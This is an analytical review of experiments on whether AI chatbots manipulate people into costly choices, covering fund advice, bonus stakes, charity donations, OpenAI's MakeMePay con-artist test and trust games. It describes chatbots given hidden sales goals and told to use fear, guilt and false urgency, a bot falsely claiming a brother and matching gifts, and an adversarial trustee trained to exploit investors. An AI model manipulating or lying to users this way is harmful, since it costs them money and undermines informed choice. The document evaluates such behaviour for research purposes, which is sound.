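*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants had a chance to win £97 and decided in advance how much of it to give to a malaria charity, after consulting ChatGPT, another participant or nobody. They rated the AI as much more convincing and trustworthy than the human advisers, but donations did not differ significantly between the groups: the averages were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. Neither kind of adviser had been given an amount to promote, and when they did suggest one, it was about £36 for both. The fund experiment, by contrast, measured how well an adviser can sell an option that someone else has chosen. A chatbot that does this well will not necessarily change people's decisions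 much when it has no assigned option to promote.

### What the mistakes cost

Greubel and colleagues report how often investors chose the worse fund, but not how much money this cost them. The expected loss can be calculated from the fee formula. The index grows by an average factor of 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.18 per period, so the expected value of *S* is 1.18 + 1.18² + … + 1.18⁶, or about 11.14. The expected loss from choosing the worse fund is therefore |4 − 0.06*x*| × 11.14 units. The following figures are calculated from the experiment's design rather than measured.

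| Amount invested per period | Better fund | Expected loss from the worse fund | Loss if the index rises every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 units | A | 8.6 pence | 12.9 pence |
| 45 units | A | 3.6 pence | 5.4 pence |
| 67 units | B | 0.06 pence | 0.08 pence |
| 100 units | B | 5.6 pence | 8.3 pence |

The expected loss from a mistake never exceeds 9 pence. Even if every additional mistake caused by the neutral chatbot had cost 8.6 pence, the average investor exposed to it would have lost only 2.5 pence. The bank participant gained £2.50 from each successful promotion, at least 29 times the investor's expected loss. In a real market, the commission would normally come out of what customers pay, so an adviser could not gain this much from such a small customer loss.

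Much more money depended on *x*, the amount invested, than on the choice of fund. Among investors who chose the right fund, one who put in 100 units could expect about 62 pence more than one who put in 45. But investing more also meant taking more risk, so nobody can call the smaller investment a mistake. Greubel and colleagues got an indisputable benchmark by testing only the choice of fund, where a few pence were at stake.

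With so little to lose, following advice without checking it could be sensible. Participants earned about 32 pence a minute on average, so avoiding a loss of 5.6 pence was worth roughly ten seconds of their time. That would weaken the conclusion that the chatbot overcame investors' judgement, because some may not have used it. But investors could not know the difference was tiny until they worked it out. They saw fees of 3 and 9 percent and had read that their bonus could be "substantial". Four in five people without advice also picked the same fund, so they did not choose as if the two were interchangeable.

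The high error rate is good evidence that a chatbot can lead many people to an option that pays them less when they have no other reason to want it. It is weak evidence of how many would follow the same advice with their savings at stake. The researchers could test this without a larger budget by paying only one randomly chosen investor in a hundred, at a hundred times the usual rate, which would turn that investor's expected 5.6 pence into 5.6 pounds.

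Greubel and colleagues argue that the stakes are high outside the laboratory because annual fees compound. Without fees, £10,000 invested at 5 percent a year grows to about £43,200 in 30 years. An annual fee of half a percent of the balance reduces this to about £37,200, a loss of 14 percent. In the experiment, choosing the wrong fund cost 2 percent of the final fund balance at 100 units and 3 percent at 45, so the losses were small mainly because the sums invested were small.

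A mistake like this can be expensive, but people might not make it as often when investing £10,000, because they would have more reason to look up the fees and 30 years in which to switch. However, the research on forgotten subscriptions gives little reason to expect that they would do either. Greubel and colleagues also cite one study in which insurance agents working for commission recommended dominated products, and another in which brokers sold dominated securities when they gained from promoting the more expensive version, so such sales do happen outside the laboratory. The error rate is still unknown for cases where a chatbot does the selling and the customer has serious money at risk.

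The researchers propose that firms screen recommendations as a safeguard. If two products offer the same benefits and one never pays more than the other, a firm should not recommend the worse one without documenting a reason specific to the customer. American rules for brokers already come close to this, since recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products is not in a customer's best interest. The screen would have to run for each customer, because fund A is a bad choice at 100 units and the right one at 45. Customer complaints would be a poor substitute, because investors whose neutral chatbot had promoted the worse fund still rated its advice 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 when it had promoted the better one.

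Many investment decisions would pass a screen for dominated choices whatever the chatbot recommended. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one aggressive and one cautious, and could revise their choices. About 37 percent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into their final portfolios. Those who saw the aggressive portfolio took more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable difference in return relative to risk. Neither portfolio was dominated, so the screen could not flag the choice of an employee who took on more risk than she could afford, even though the advice might have harmed her badly.

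## Giving up a bonus after talking to a chatbot

The Korean employees could take on more risk without clearly making a mistake. The same problem affects a test by Akbulut and colleagues in which participants could stake a one-dollar bonus. It was one of three tests in their evaluation where people could give up money after talking to Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

### Nine studies with the same plan

The researchers ran a separate study for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. They recruited 3,590 people in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India, and randomly assigned them to three groups of roughly equal size:

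- **Cards:** participants turned over static cards that mostly favoured one side, and did not talk to an AI.
- **Goal-only chatbot:** Gemini had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- **Manipulative chatbot:** Gemini had the same kind of hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

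Participants talked with the chatbot for at least five exchanges and gave their view before and after the conversation. They were then asked to do one thing that cost nothing, such as signing a petition, and one that involved money.

The cards were as one-sided as the chatbots. In the finance studies, for example, a participant saw three cards praising the promoted fund and three criticising the other. The experiment therefore compares two forms of one-sided persuasion, and if they have equal effects, both may still have influenced people a good deal.

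### Three ways to part with a bonus

In the policy studies, participants considered a question such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. They could then donate part or all of a guaranteed bonus (3 dollars, 3 pounds or 180 rupees) to a non-profit campaigning on the issue, in steps of 10 percent. The researchers had invented the non-profits and barred participants from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look the organisations up.

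In the finance studies, participants could stake any part of their extra bonus on invented funds and a market replay that never ran. The bonus was 1 dollar or 1 pound. For India, it is listed as 180 rupees in the paper's main text but 60 rupees in the instructions to participants.

In the health studies, participants compared two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One was more effective, and the other had fewer known risks. Participants could give up part of their bonus for a trial of the one they preferred. A fifth of the bonus bought three days' supply, and each further fifth bought one more day.

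The money followed the participant's own final view. Someone who heard the case for facial recognition and still opposed it got the chance to donate to a group that opposed it. Similarly, participants staked the bonus on their own mix of funds, whichever fund the chatbot had promoted. The tasks show whether people will back a conclusion with money, but a person who pays has not necessarily done what the chatbot wanted. (The paper elsewhere describes the donation measure as giving to a cause that matches the chatbot's goal, so it is unclear how the researchers counted gifts to the other side.)

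The appendix lists how much each result of the replay would pay, but the paper does not report what participants received. It says that someone who donated 40 percent was "under the impression" that they would keep the other 60 percent, and that the study did no real-world harm. This suggests that everyone got the full bonus. If so, nobody lost money in any of the nine studies.

### How many people paid

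The percentages below come from the paper's counts. The odds ratios compare each chatbot with the cards, and the brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. An interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

| Task | Cards | Goal-only chatbot | Manipulative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donated to a non-profit | 12.1% | 14.6%; 1.25 (0.98–1.58) | 14.7%; 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Staked the extra bonus | 52.1% | 59.9%; 1.38 (1.16–1.63) | 62.3%; 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
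| Paid for a supplement trial | 9.7% | 9.9%; 1.02 (0.77–1.36) | 11.0%; 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

The condition made a statistically significant difference to what people did with their money only in finance. Both chatbots had a larger effect there than the cards, and the 2.4-point gap between the two chatbots could easily be due to chance.

The intervals for the two tasks overlap, and chance could well explain the difference between 1.25 and 1.52, so the results don't show that chatbots can get people to stake money but not to donate it. Donations were also much rarer than stakes, which makes an effect harder to detect. In the two chatbot groups combined, 14.6 percent of people donated, compared with 12.1 percent of those who read cards. This is weak evidence of a small effect, because chance alone would produce a gap that large 3 to 4 percent of the time, before any correction for the 24 tests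 the researchers ran.

The differences between groups look smaller on health, partly because the cards did so well. Among people who started out neutral or already leaning towards the promoted supplement, 57.7 percent of card readers became much more committed to it, compared with 50 percent of goal-only chatbot users. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the cards may have been unusually appealing because they looked like reviews from a focus group, and that Gemini's safety training on health may have made it less engaging. Participants rated the goal-only chatbot's helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5 on health and 4.3 on policy.

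People in India donated and paid for supplements more often than people in Britain and the United States. The researchers take such differences as a sign that findings about manipulation may not carry over from one country to another. They may be right, but these tests combined all the conditions within each country, so they show that people in India were more willing to give up a bonus, not whether the chatbots had a larger or smaller effect on them than on people in the other two countries.

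All these figures measure how many participants gave money, regardless of the amount. A participant who gave 30 cents counts the same as one who gave 3 dollars, so nobody can use the figures to calculate what a conversation with the chatbot would have cost the average user.

### Whether staking the bonus was a loss

Participants read that a staked bonus would double if their strategy gained more than 5 percent in the replay, halve if it lost more than 5 percent, and otherwise stay the same. The instructions gave no probabilities. If *p* is the chance of doubling and *q* the chance of halving, a staked pound is worth on average

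2*p* + (1 − *p* − *q*) + 0.5*q* = 1 + *p* − 0.5*q*

Staking money therefore yields a profit on average as long as the chance of doubling it is more than half the chance of halving it. If all three results were equally likely, a staked pound would return about £1.17 on average.

The fund descriptions made the bet look even better. British and American participants read that the safer fund might gain around 8 percent in a good year and lose around 2 percent in a bad one. If the replay covered one such year, a person who had put everything into the safer fund would double her bonus in a good year and keep it in a bad one, so she had no apparent way to lose. The riskier fund might gain or lose 25 percent or more, which would double or halve the bonus. If good and bad years were equally likely, each pound staked would return an average of £1.50 in the safer fund and £1.25 in the riskier one. A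 mix of the two could lose money in a bad year only if more than about 13 percent of it was in the riskier fund.

So, as far as participants could tell, those who kept the bonus were turning down a favourable bet. The manipulative chatbot got about 10 more people in every 100 to accept it. If the odds were equal, each of those extra people could expect to gain up to 17 pence, and the chatbot would have left its users slightly better off than the cards did. A cautious person might still prefer the certain pound, but that is a matter of taste and doesn't make the extra stakes losses.

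The comprehension quiz may have encouraged people to stake their bonus. It asked what they would receive if they kept the bonus, if the replay returned 3 percent, and if it returned 14 percent, but not what they would receive if it fell. Every group took the quiz, so it can't explain why chatbot users staked more often, but it may help explain why half the card readers staked theirs.

The published counts also don't separate the people who staked by which fund the chatbot had promoted to them. This matters because someone persuaded to choose the riskier fund could lose 50 pence, while the safer fund carried almost no risk.

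The task would be a better test of harm with different payouts. Suppose the researchers had announced that a staked pound was equally likely to become £1.20, £1 or 50 pence. Each staked pound would then return 90 pence on average, so people whom a chatbot persuaded to stake would lose money on average. The fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues is stricter, since its worse fund pays less in every market.

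The donation and supplement tasks come closer to a loss because participants believed they were giving the money up for good, but they also expected to support a cause they agreed with or try a product they had chosen. Even when the charity is real, a gift like this need not harm the giver. The chatbots clearly affected what people did with their money in only one task, where people could expect to get more of it back.

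### More manipulation, the same donations

The researchers also measured how often Gemini tried to manipulate people. They had a language model check its replies in the policy studies for eight cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or belittling an out-group
- making people doubt the information around them
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
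- false urgency or scarcity

The manipulative chatbot used at least one cue in 30.3 percent of its replies, and the goal-only chatbot in 8.8 percent.

The first rate is more than three times the second, but nearly the same share of people donated after talking to each chatbot (175 of 1,193 for the manipulative one and 174 of 1,192 for the goal-only one). The experiment could have missed a difference of two or three percentage points, but a much larger one is unlikely. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how many people signed the petition or switched sides.

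Some cues were associated with larger changes in belief and others with smaller ones. This is poor evidence of which cues work, because a chatbot may appeal to fear mainly when someone resists. The automatic checker was also 94.8 percent accurate on clear examples but 57.3 percent accurate on a set of difficult ones, and its errors would tend to obscure any real link between cues and outcomes.

In another test, the researchers had a language model play the participant, which let them include a chatbot that simply helped the user decide. Only 1.9 percent of its replies contained a manipulative cue, compared with 22.3 percent for a chatbot with a hidden goal and 64.5 percent for one told to manipulate. The simulated users apparently drew out more manipulation than real people did, so the absolute rates mean little. But the gap between the helpful chatbot and the one with a hidden goal suggests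 that a company could make a sales assistant manipulative just by giving it something to sell, without telling it to manipulate.

The researchers did not count manipulative cues in the finance conversations because they had checked the method only on policy conversations, so they can't say whether manipulation led people to stake the bonus. They suggest that talking to a chatbot may have let participants engage more deeply with the technical details than reading cards did. If so, part of the effect was rational persuasion. They call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it may include both rational persuasion and manipulation.

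### How developers use the results

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could plausibly result. That November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applied the threshold to the new model. The company found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the non-AI baseline but not significantly more effective than earlier models, and that it stayed below the alert threshold, a lower mark meant to give early warning. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the manipulation threshold and, after similar checks in other areas, judged it acceptable to release.

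These experiments cannot establish whether the model could cause severe harm, however strong or weak its effect on the bonus. The stakes were at most a few dollars, and they were not real, because the researchers considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm. Each participant had one conversation, whereas a real user may return to the same chatbot for months. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, the company's own announcement of the research, that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

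The experiments are better suited to comparing one model with another. If both are tested with the same tasks, cards and stakes, many of the design's faults affect them equally. But a developer who compares each model only with the one before could miss a slow rise in the share of people who stake the bonus. If five successive models each raised that share by 2 percentage points, the total increase would be 10 points, as large as the gap between the manipulative chatbot and the cards. Yet with about 1,100 people in each group, none of the comparisons would be likely to reach statistical significance. Comparing every new model with the same earlier model would reveal the increase.

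Other developers' safety documents now cover harmful manipulation too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), published in April, assesses it alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Developers can test for it in very different ways, however. Many existing benchmarks count how often a model writes something deceptive or manipulative, and some use simulated users. Akbulut and colleagues argue that such tests cannot measure success, because manipulation succeeds only if it changes a person's mind or behaviour. Their donation figures support this. One chatbot would have scored more than three times as high as the other on a benchmark that counted manipulative cues, but people were equally likely with either chatbot to give money to its cause or its opponents'.

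## Donations raised by chatbots: a cost that may not be a harm

In Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies, the non-profits that participants thought they were supporting did not exist. A donation to a real charity costs the donor money, but someone else receives it, so the donation is not obviously a harm.

The main experiment on such gifts comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and the University of Oxford. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared a chatbot with professional fundraisers. They have since revised the paper and retitled it *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

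### One pound for Save the Children

The researchers recruited participants online, paid them about £12 an hour and gave each a £1 bonus. Each participant then had a text conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 canvassers from the fundraising company AppcoUK, or, in the control group, an AI that discussed a neutral topic. Afterwards participants could give any part of the bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a machine.

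Hackenburg and colleagues picked the charity to suit the canvassers, whose team had raised £824,297 for it from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the best four won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Claude was instructed to use a single strategy, giving concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. The paper's main text mentions no such instruction for the canvassers, though they could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply.

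| Comparison | Extra amount given, out of £1 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude against neutral conversation | 17.2p | 11.3p to 23.1p |
| Canvassers against neutral conversation | 6.4p | 0.0p to 12.8p |
| Claude against canvassers | 10.8p | 6.4p to 15.1p |

The June paper describes the AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio compares the increases in average donations over the control group, which were 17.2 pence for Claude and 6.4 pence for the canvassers. It does not mean that people who talked to Claude gave nearly three times as much money. If the control group gave 30 pence on average, for example, participants would have given 36.4 pence after talking to a canvasser and 47.2 pence after talking to Claude, which is 1.3 times as much. The two ratios would be the same only if the control group had given nothing.

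The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 13 pence. If Claude's lead is 10.8 pence, the ratio is 1.9 when the canvassers' effect is 12 pence and 6.4 when it is 2 pence. In the revised paper, Claude's effect is 21.3 pence and the canvassers' is 6.6 pence, a ratio of 3.2. The lead in pence is a sounder basis for comparison, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

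Claude persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did (by 6 percentage points), and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average. Participants also rated Claude higher on all seven persuasion techniques the researchers asked about, although it had instructions to use only one. The techniques included leading people through growing commitments and making them imagine regretting a refusal. If Claude did use these techniques, some of the money came from pressure rather than facts. But people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about it generously, and participants also found Claude more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

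In the earlier petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found a much smaller effect on donations of 8 pence, or 4.9 percent of bonuses that ranged from 50 pence to £4. Those chatbots were used to seek signatures, though, so any donation was a side effect. The effect was only modestly larger, at 12 pence, among participants with bonuses of £2 or £4.

### Who donors thought they were talking to

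Researchers first used donations to Save the Children to measure persuasion in conversations between people. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected 1,017 online dialogues, which they planned to use to build a persuasive chatbot. In each dialogue, one participant tried to persuade another to donate part of the payment for the task. They chose donations partly for ethical reasons, because successful persuasion would benefit children.

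Of the people being persuaded, 54 percent donated something. The paper has no group that was offered the chance to donate without any persuasion, so the figure doesn't show how many gave because they were persuaded. The paper does show why experimenters should not rely on what people promise in a conversation. Participants entered their final amount privately, and in a closely studied subset, 88 of the 236 who had agreed to donate gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised.

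In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) replaced human persuaders with a chatbot that followed a fixed agenda and reused lines from their dialogues. They paid 790 people 2 dollars each and let them donate any part of it. Half saw the name "Jessie" beside every message from the chatbot, and half saw "Jessie (bot)". Overall, 45 percent donated.

The label hardly changed whether people thought they were talking to a human: 36.1 percent of those who saw "Jessie (bot)" thought so, compared with 34.3 percent of those who saw only "Jessie". People who thought their partner was human had about 1.6 times the odds of donating. This is weak evidence that the belief led them to donate, because Shi and colleagues could randomise the label but not the belief. A smooth conversation might make someone both mistake the bot for a person and feel like giving.

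Among participants who believed the label they saw, those shown the bot label donated less often. But this subset includes only about a third of those who saw "Jessie" and nearly two thirds of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", so the two groups are no longer comparable random samples. The experiment shows that a label can fail to convince people that they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't settle whether telling them so makes them less likely to donate.

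### When the donor is another model

OpenAI's MakeMePay test replaces the human donor with a language model. Another model plays a con artist and tries to get money out of this "mark", which is told to behave as if it had 100 dollars. Nobody gains or loses anything. The outcome depends heavily on the mark's instructions. Inspect's *Make Me Pay* describes a default mark that is cautious and rational, a "guarded" one that is warned the other party will try to deceive it, and a "generous" one whose goal is to give the money away as soon as possible.

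Sherwood News reports that OpenAI's o1 model got money from the mark in about 25 percent of conversations before the company added safety measures and about 11 percent afterwards. The drop could mean that the model became less persuasive or that it refused more often to play a con artist. Either way, the score doesn't measure how many people would have paid.

MakeMePay is still available but no longer has an obvious role in OpenAI's safety rules. In April 2025 the company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to track capabilities that could cause severe harm. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways, including its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025)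 reported criticism of the removal. OpenAI may still run MakeMePay internally. Anyone else can run the version in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software, which its maintainers updated in February 2026.

### Scoring a one-dollar gift

Suppose Dana receives a $2 bonus, talks to a fundraising chatbot and gives $1 to a children's charity. Without the conversation, she would have given nothing.

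An experimenter who counts only cash would record a participant's 1 dollar donation as a 1 dollar loss. (If the participant would have given 40 cents anyway, the chatbot cost her 60 cents.) This is the simplest way to score the donation, and it treats money given to charity as if it had been lost.

The experimenter could also score the donation as a purchase. Dana has spent a dollar to help a child, much as she might spend $6 on a lamp. If she would knowingly pay up to $1.50 for the help that a dollar provides, she is 50 cents better off. The chatbot may even have helped her by telling her about something she cares about.

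Now suppose the chatbot promised to match Dana's donation. Shi and colleagues' bot could make this promise. It could also say "I will donate to Save the Children myself" and tell a story about giving to charity with its brother instead of exchanging birthday presents. A person could say such things truthfully, but the bot had no money and no brother. Dana believes the charity will receive $2 if she gives $1. If each dollar the charity receives is worth 70 cents to her, she expects $1.40 of value for her dollar, a gain of 40 cents. But the charity receives only her own dollar, so she gets 70 cents of value and is 30 cents worse off.

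If she valued each dollar delivered at $1.50, the gift would still leave her 50 cents better off, even though the chatbot had told her the same lie. She would have suffered process harm but not outcome harm. In every version of the example, the experimenter records the same $1 donation.

### Telling the cases apart

A donation can count as a purchase of something valuable only if the recipient is real. Wang, Shi and both of Hackenburg's teams used real charities or campaigning organisations. But a real recipient doesn't rule out harm, because a chatbot can lie to raise money for a good charity.

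The experimenter therefore needs to know whether the persuader's statements were true. The lines that Shi and colleagues reused were not true. Hackenburg and colleagues' June 2026 paper describes an automated system that extracted factual claims from the persuaders' messages and checked them by searching the web. In the paper's separate conversations about policy, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Average accuracy is not enough to judge a particular gift, because one false statement about where the money goes can matter more than twenty true ones about child poverty.

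Disclosure matters because a donor may care who is asking. A story about a brother, for example, persuades her only if she thinks the teller has one. Among these studies, only Shi and colleagues varied disclosure, and many of their participants didn't believe the label. The chatbots in the petition experiments were instructed not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. Withholding such facts makes a gift weaker evidence of what the donor would have chosen with full information, though it doesn't turn a worthwhile gift into a loss.

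The most direct check would be to let participants change their gift after a debriefing, with only the second amount counting, as Salvi and colleagues did with their e-books. None of the four donation papers describes such an offer in its main text. The offer would have to be private, because donors might let a gift they regretted stand to avoid the embarrassment of taking money back from a children's charity. The control group should get the same offer, since some people will change their minds for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

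In the petition experiments, participants could then redirect the money raised for the campaigning organisation to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator, before they were debriefed. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the organisation. Redirecting it would not have returned any of it to them, so this choice measures whether they stayed loyal to the cause, and the chatbot may have created that loyalty.

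None of the studies asked donors later whether they regretted giving. The closest evidence comes from a follow-up in September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations about Save the Children, when the researchers offered participants another £1 bonus and another chance to donate. They could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation. If many donors had come to resent the first gift, they might have given less than the control group the second time, and the follow-up offers no sign of that. But a person can regret one donation and still make another, or be glad of the first and not give again because she feels she has done her share.

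### A measure of influence

There is a good case for using donations to measure influence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, changes in attitude poorly predicted what people did. A donation is itself an act, and its size can vary by the penny. Using a real charity also lets the experimenter put money at stake without sending participants' bonuses to a scammer.

Donations are an imperfect measure even of influence. Participants had just received the pound from the researchers and may have parted with it more easily than with their own money. They could also guess from a ten-minute appeal in a paid study what the researchers hoped to see. Because the control conversation was about something else, the 17.2 pence includes whatever people would have given after just reading a leaflet about the charity.

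The objection to using donations as a measure of harm is more serious, because better measurement would not remove it. A chatbot that raised 17 pence with accurate facts would get the same score as one that raised 17 pence with invented ones, and a skilled, honest fundraiser would score as more harmful than a clumsy liar. Counting everyone affected makes the problem worse, since a pound may do more for a child in a war zone than for the participant who gave it up. A persuader could also do harm at no extra cost to the donor, by steering a gift she would have made anyway towards a charity that uses it badly.

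Donations are therefore good evidence that a chatbot can get people to give small sums, but they don't by themselves show that it left those people worse off. The skill could still be dangerous, because participants persuaded by a chatbot usually can't check whether their money will arrive, so a model that raises money well for a real charity might also do so for a fake one. It is uncertain how much of the skill would carry over, since a fake charity would lack a famous name and the model might refuse to raise money for it.

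An experimenter could get closer to measuring harm by randomly assigning participants to an honest chatbot or a lying one. Both would raise money for the same charity with the same true facts, but the lying one would also falsely promise to match each gift. If participants gave an average of 20 pence to the honest chatbot and 28 pence to the lying one, the false promise would have raised an extra 8 pence per person. Some of those donors might still think the money well spent, so the experimenter would need to tell them the truth and let them choose again how much to give.

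## Trusting an AI counterpart in investment games and paid quizzes

An investor, unlike a charity donor, expects her money back, so she suffers a loss if the other party keeps it. Economists have long studied such losses with the trust game, or investment game, which comes from Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995).

### Sending money and hoping for some back

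Suppose an investor has 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a stranger, the trustee. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the trustee decides how much of the tripled sum to return. She sends 10, and the trustee receives 30 and returns 6. She ends with 16, so trusting the trustee cost her 4 of the 20 units she could have kept. An even split of the 30 would have left her with 25, so the trustee's choice cost her 9 units if an even split is the right standard, which the trustee may dispute.

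A trustee who cares only about money returns nothing, and an investor who foresees this sends nothing. In the 1995 experiment, strangers played once, anonymously, and each investor had $10. According to Futility Closet's *The Trust Game* (2021), 30 of the 32 investors sent money, and investors sent $5.16 and got back $4.66 on average. Ashraf and colleagues (2006) point out in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that investors also lost money on average in many later experiments. Because people also lose money by trusting other people, an experimenter needs a human trustee for comparison before blaming a loss on an AI trustee.

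In the deception game in Gneezy's *Deception* (2005), a sender knows what two options would pay both players, and a receiver who doesn't know chooses between them. The sender first tells the receiver, truthfully or not, which option pays the receiver more. Suppose option A pays the sender 5 dollars and the receiver 15, while option B pays the sender 6 and the receiver 5. If the sender says B is better for the receiver and the receiver believes it, the lie earns the sender 1 dollar and costs the receiver 10. Gneezy found that people lied more often when they had more to gain, and less often when the lie would cost the receiver more. The experimenter can calculate the receiver's loss exactly. Counting lies can't replace that calculation, because a sender who expects not to be believed can mislead by telling the truth.

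### A trustee trained to profit from people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a machine to play the trustee. The machine used no language and could influence people only through the amounts it returned, so the experiment is a precursor to research on chatbots. Participants received 20 new units in each of ten rounds, and the trustee could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the tripled investment.

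The researchers first had 232 people play against a trustee that picked among these five repayments at random. They then trained a small neural network on the records to predict how much a person would invest next, given everything that had happened so far. People generally invested more after a larger repayment.

The researchers then used the trained network in place of human investors to train a second network, the trustee, by trial and error, because training it against real people would have taken far too many games. They rewarded one version for its own earnings and penalised another for any gap between the two players' final totals. In the next stage, 209 new participants played against the profit-seeking trustee and 155 against the fairness-seeking one. During these games, the first network tracked each participant's moves and passed a summary to the trustee so that it could adapt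 to that person.

The profit-seeking trustee started with high repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little at the start, it returned up to 75 percent to encourage her. The experimenter triples the investment, so the investor breaks even when the trustee returns a third. For example, an investor who sends 4 units and gets back 75 percent of 12 gains 5 units. If she then sends 16 and gets back 25 percent of 48, she loses 4.

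The fairness-seeking trustee also made generous early repayments to people who invested little. When an investor sends fewer than 5 units, the trustee ends the round with less than the investor even if it keeps everything, so it could equalise earnings only by getting the investor to send more. When someone invested 10 units, it returned about 30 percent, which left each player with roughly 20. An experimenter who looked only at the opening rounds might not be able to tell which trustee would later exploit the investor.

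The profit-seeking trustee earned significantly more than the other two. The paper shows what human investors earned in a chart but gives no averages in the text, and the trustee's earnings are not enough to work them out. If an investor sends a total of *I* units over the ten rounds, tripling adds 2*I* units to the 200 she received, so

Investor's earnings = 200 + 2*I* − trustee's earnings

The profit-seeking trustee earned roughly 260 to 300 units in simulations, depending on the training settings, according to charts in the *Supplementary Information*. It earned slightly less against real people. If the trustee earned 280 units, someone who had sent it 120 in total would end with 160, which is 40 less than if she had kept everything. Someone who had sent 160 would end with 240, which is still less than the trustee earned but 40 more than if she had kept everything.

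Comparing these investors with those who faced the random trustee would not show whether they lost money either. The random trustee returned half of the tripled money on average, or 1.5 units for each unit sent, so an investor could do worse than that and still make a profit. The sums were also tiny. Each unit was worth one cent, so an investor who kept everything for ten rounds earned 2 dollars.

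In another of the paper's experiments, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned them a cent. A trained adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but it got people to choose its preferred square 70 percent of the time, mainly by assigning the other square's rewards when people were unlikely to choose it. Someone who always chose the same square would have earned the same from either, so the adversary influenced people's choices without steering them to a worse option. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) later gave both tasks to language models as players, which tests how easily someone can exploit a model rather than a person.

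### Language models as trustees

In newer trust games with language models, people often lose money by trusting too little. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, had people play five economic games in which ChatGPT sometimes decided for the other player. When participants knew ChatGPT was deciding, they showed less trust and cooperation, and they made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games. When they weren't sure whether a person or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as they did with people.

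An investor who sends nothing keeps her 20 units, but she could have had 30 by sending them all if the trustee would have returned half of the tripled money. A warning that makes people distrust every AI system could therefore cost them money, even though it would also protect them from dishonest systems.

*Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (2026) varied how warm and how competent the trustee seemed in a trust game, and people trusted AI agents less when they seemed less warm. In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026), people played a seven-round investment game with advice from a chatbot that the researchers had set to fail in rounds four and six. Those with a friend-like chatbot kept investing more steadily than those with a servant-like one. Continuing to invest made sense if the failures were bad luck, but if they showed that the advice was poor,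 the friendly manner would make people slower to cut their losses.

An experimenter also has to know how much the counterpart returns before calling trust misplaced. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) estimates this for language models as trustees. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* (2025) comes closer to a test of persuasion, because trustees wrote the investor a message before she decided how much to send. Each point was worth 10 cents. A study of harm could use this set-up to test whether investors who send more after an AI-written message also get more back.

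### Trust, risk and kindness

An investor who sends 10 units and gets back 6 may have misjudged the other player, the trustee, but she may also have knowingly taken a gamble or wanted the trustee to have the money. Suppose three investors each send 10 units to trustees who are equally likely to return 6 or 18, and all three get back 6.

| Investor | What she or he expected back | Sent when the trustee can return nothing | Staked on a lottery with the same odds |
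|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 15 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Karl | 6 or 18, equally likely | 0 | 10 |
| Nina | 6 | 10 | 0 |

All three lost 4 units, but only Ruth misplaced her trust. She expected too much, and she turns down the investment once she knows the real odds. Karl understood the odds and was unlucky. Nina expected to lose 4 units and was content to pay that much to make a stranger richer.

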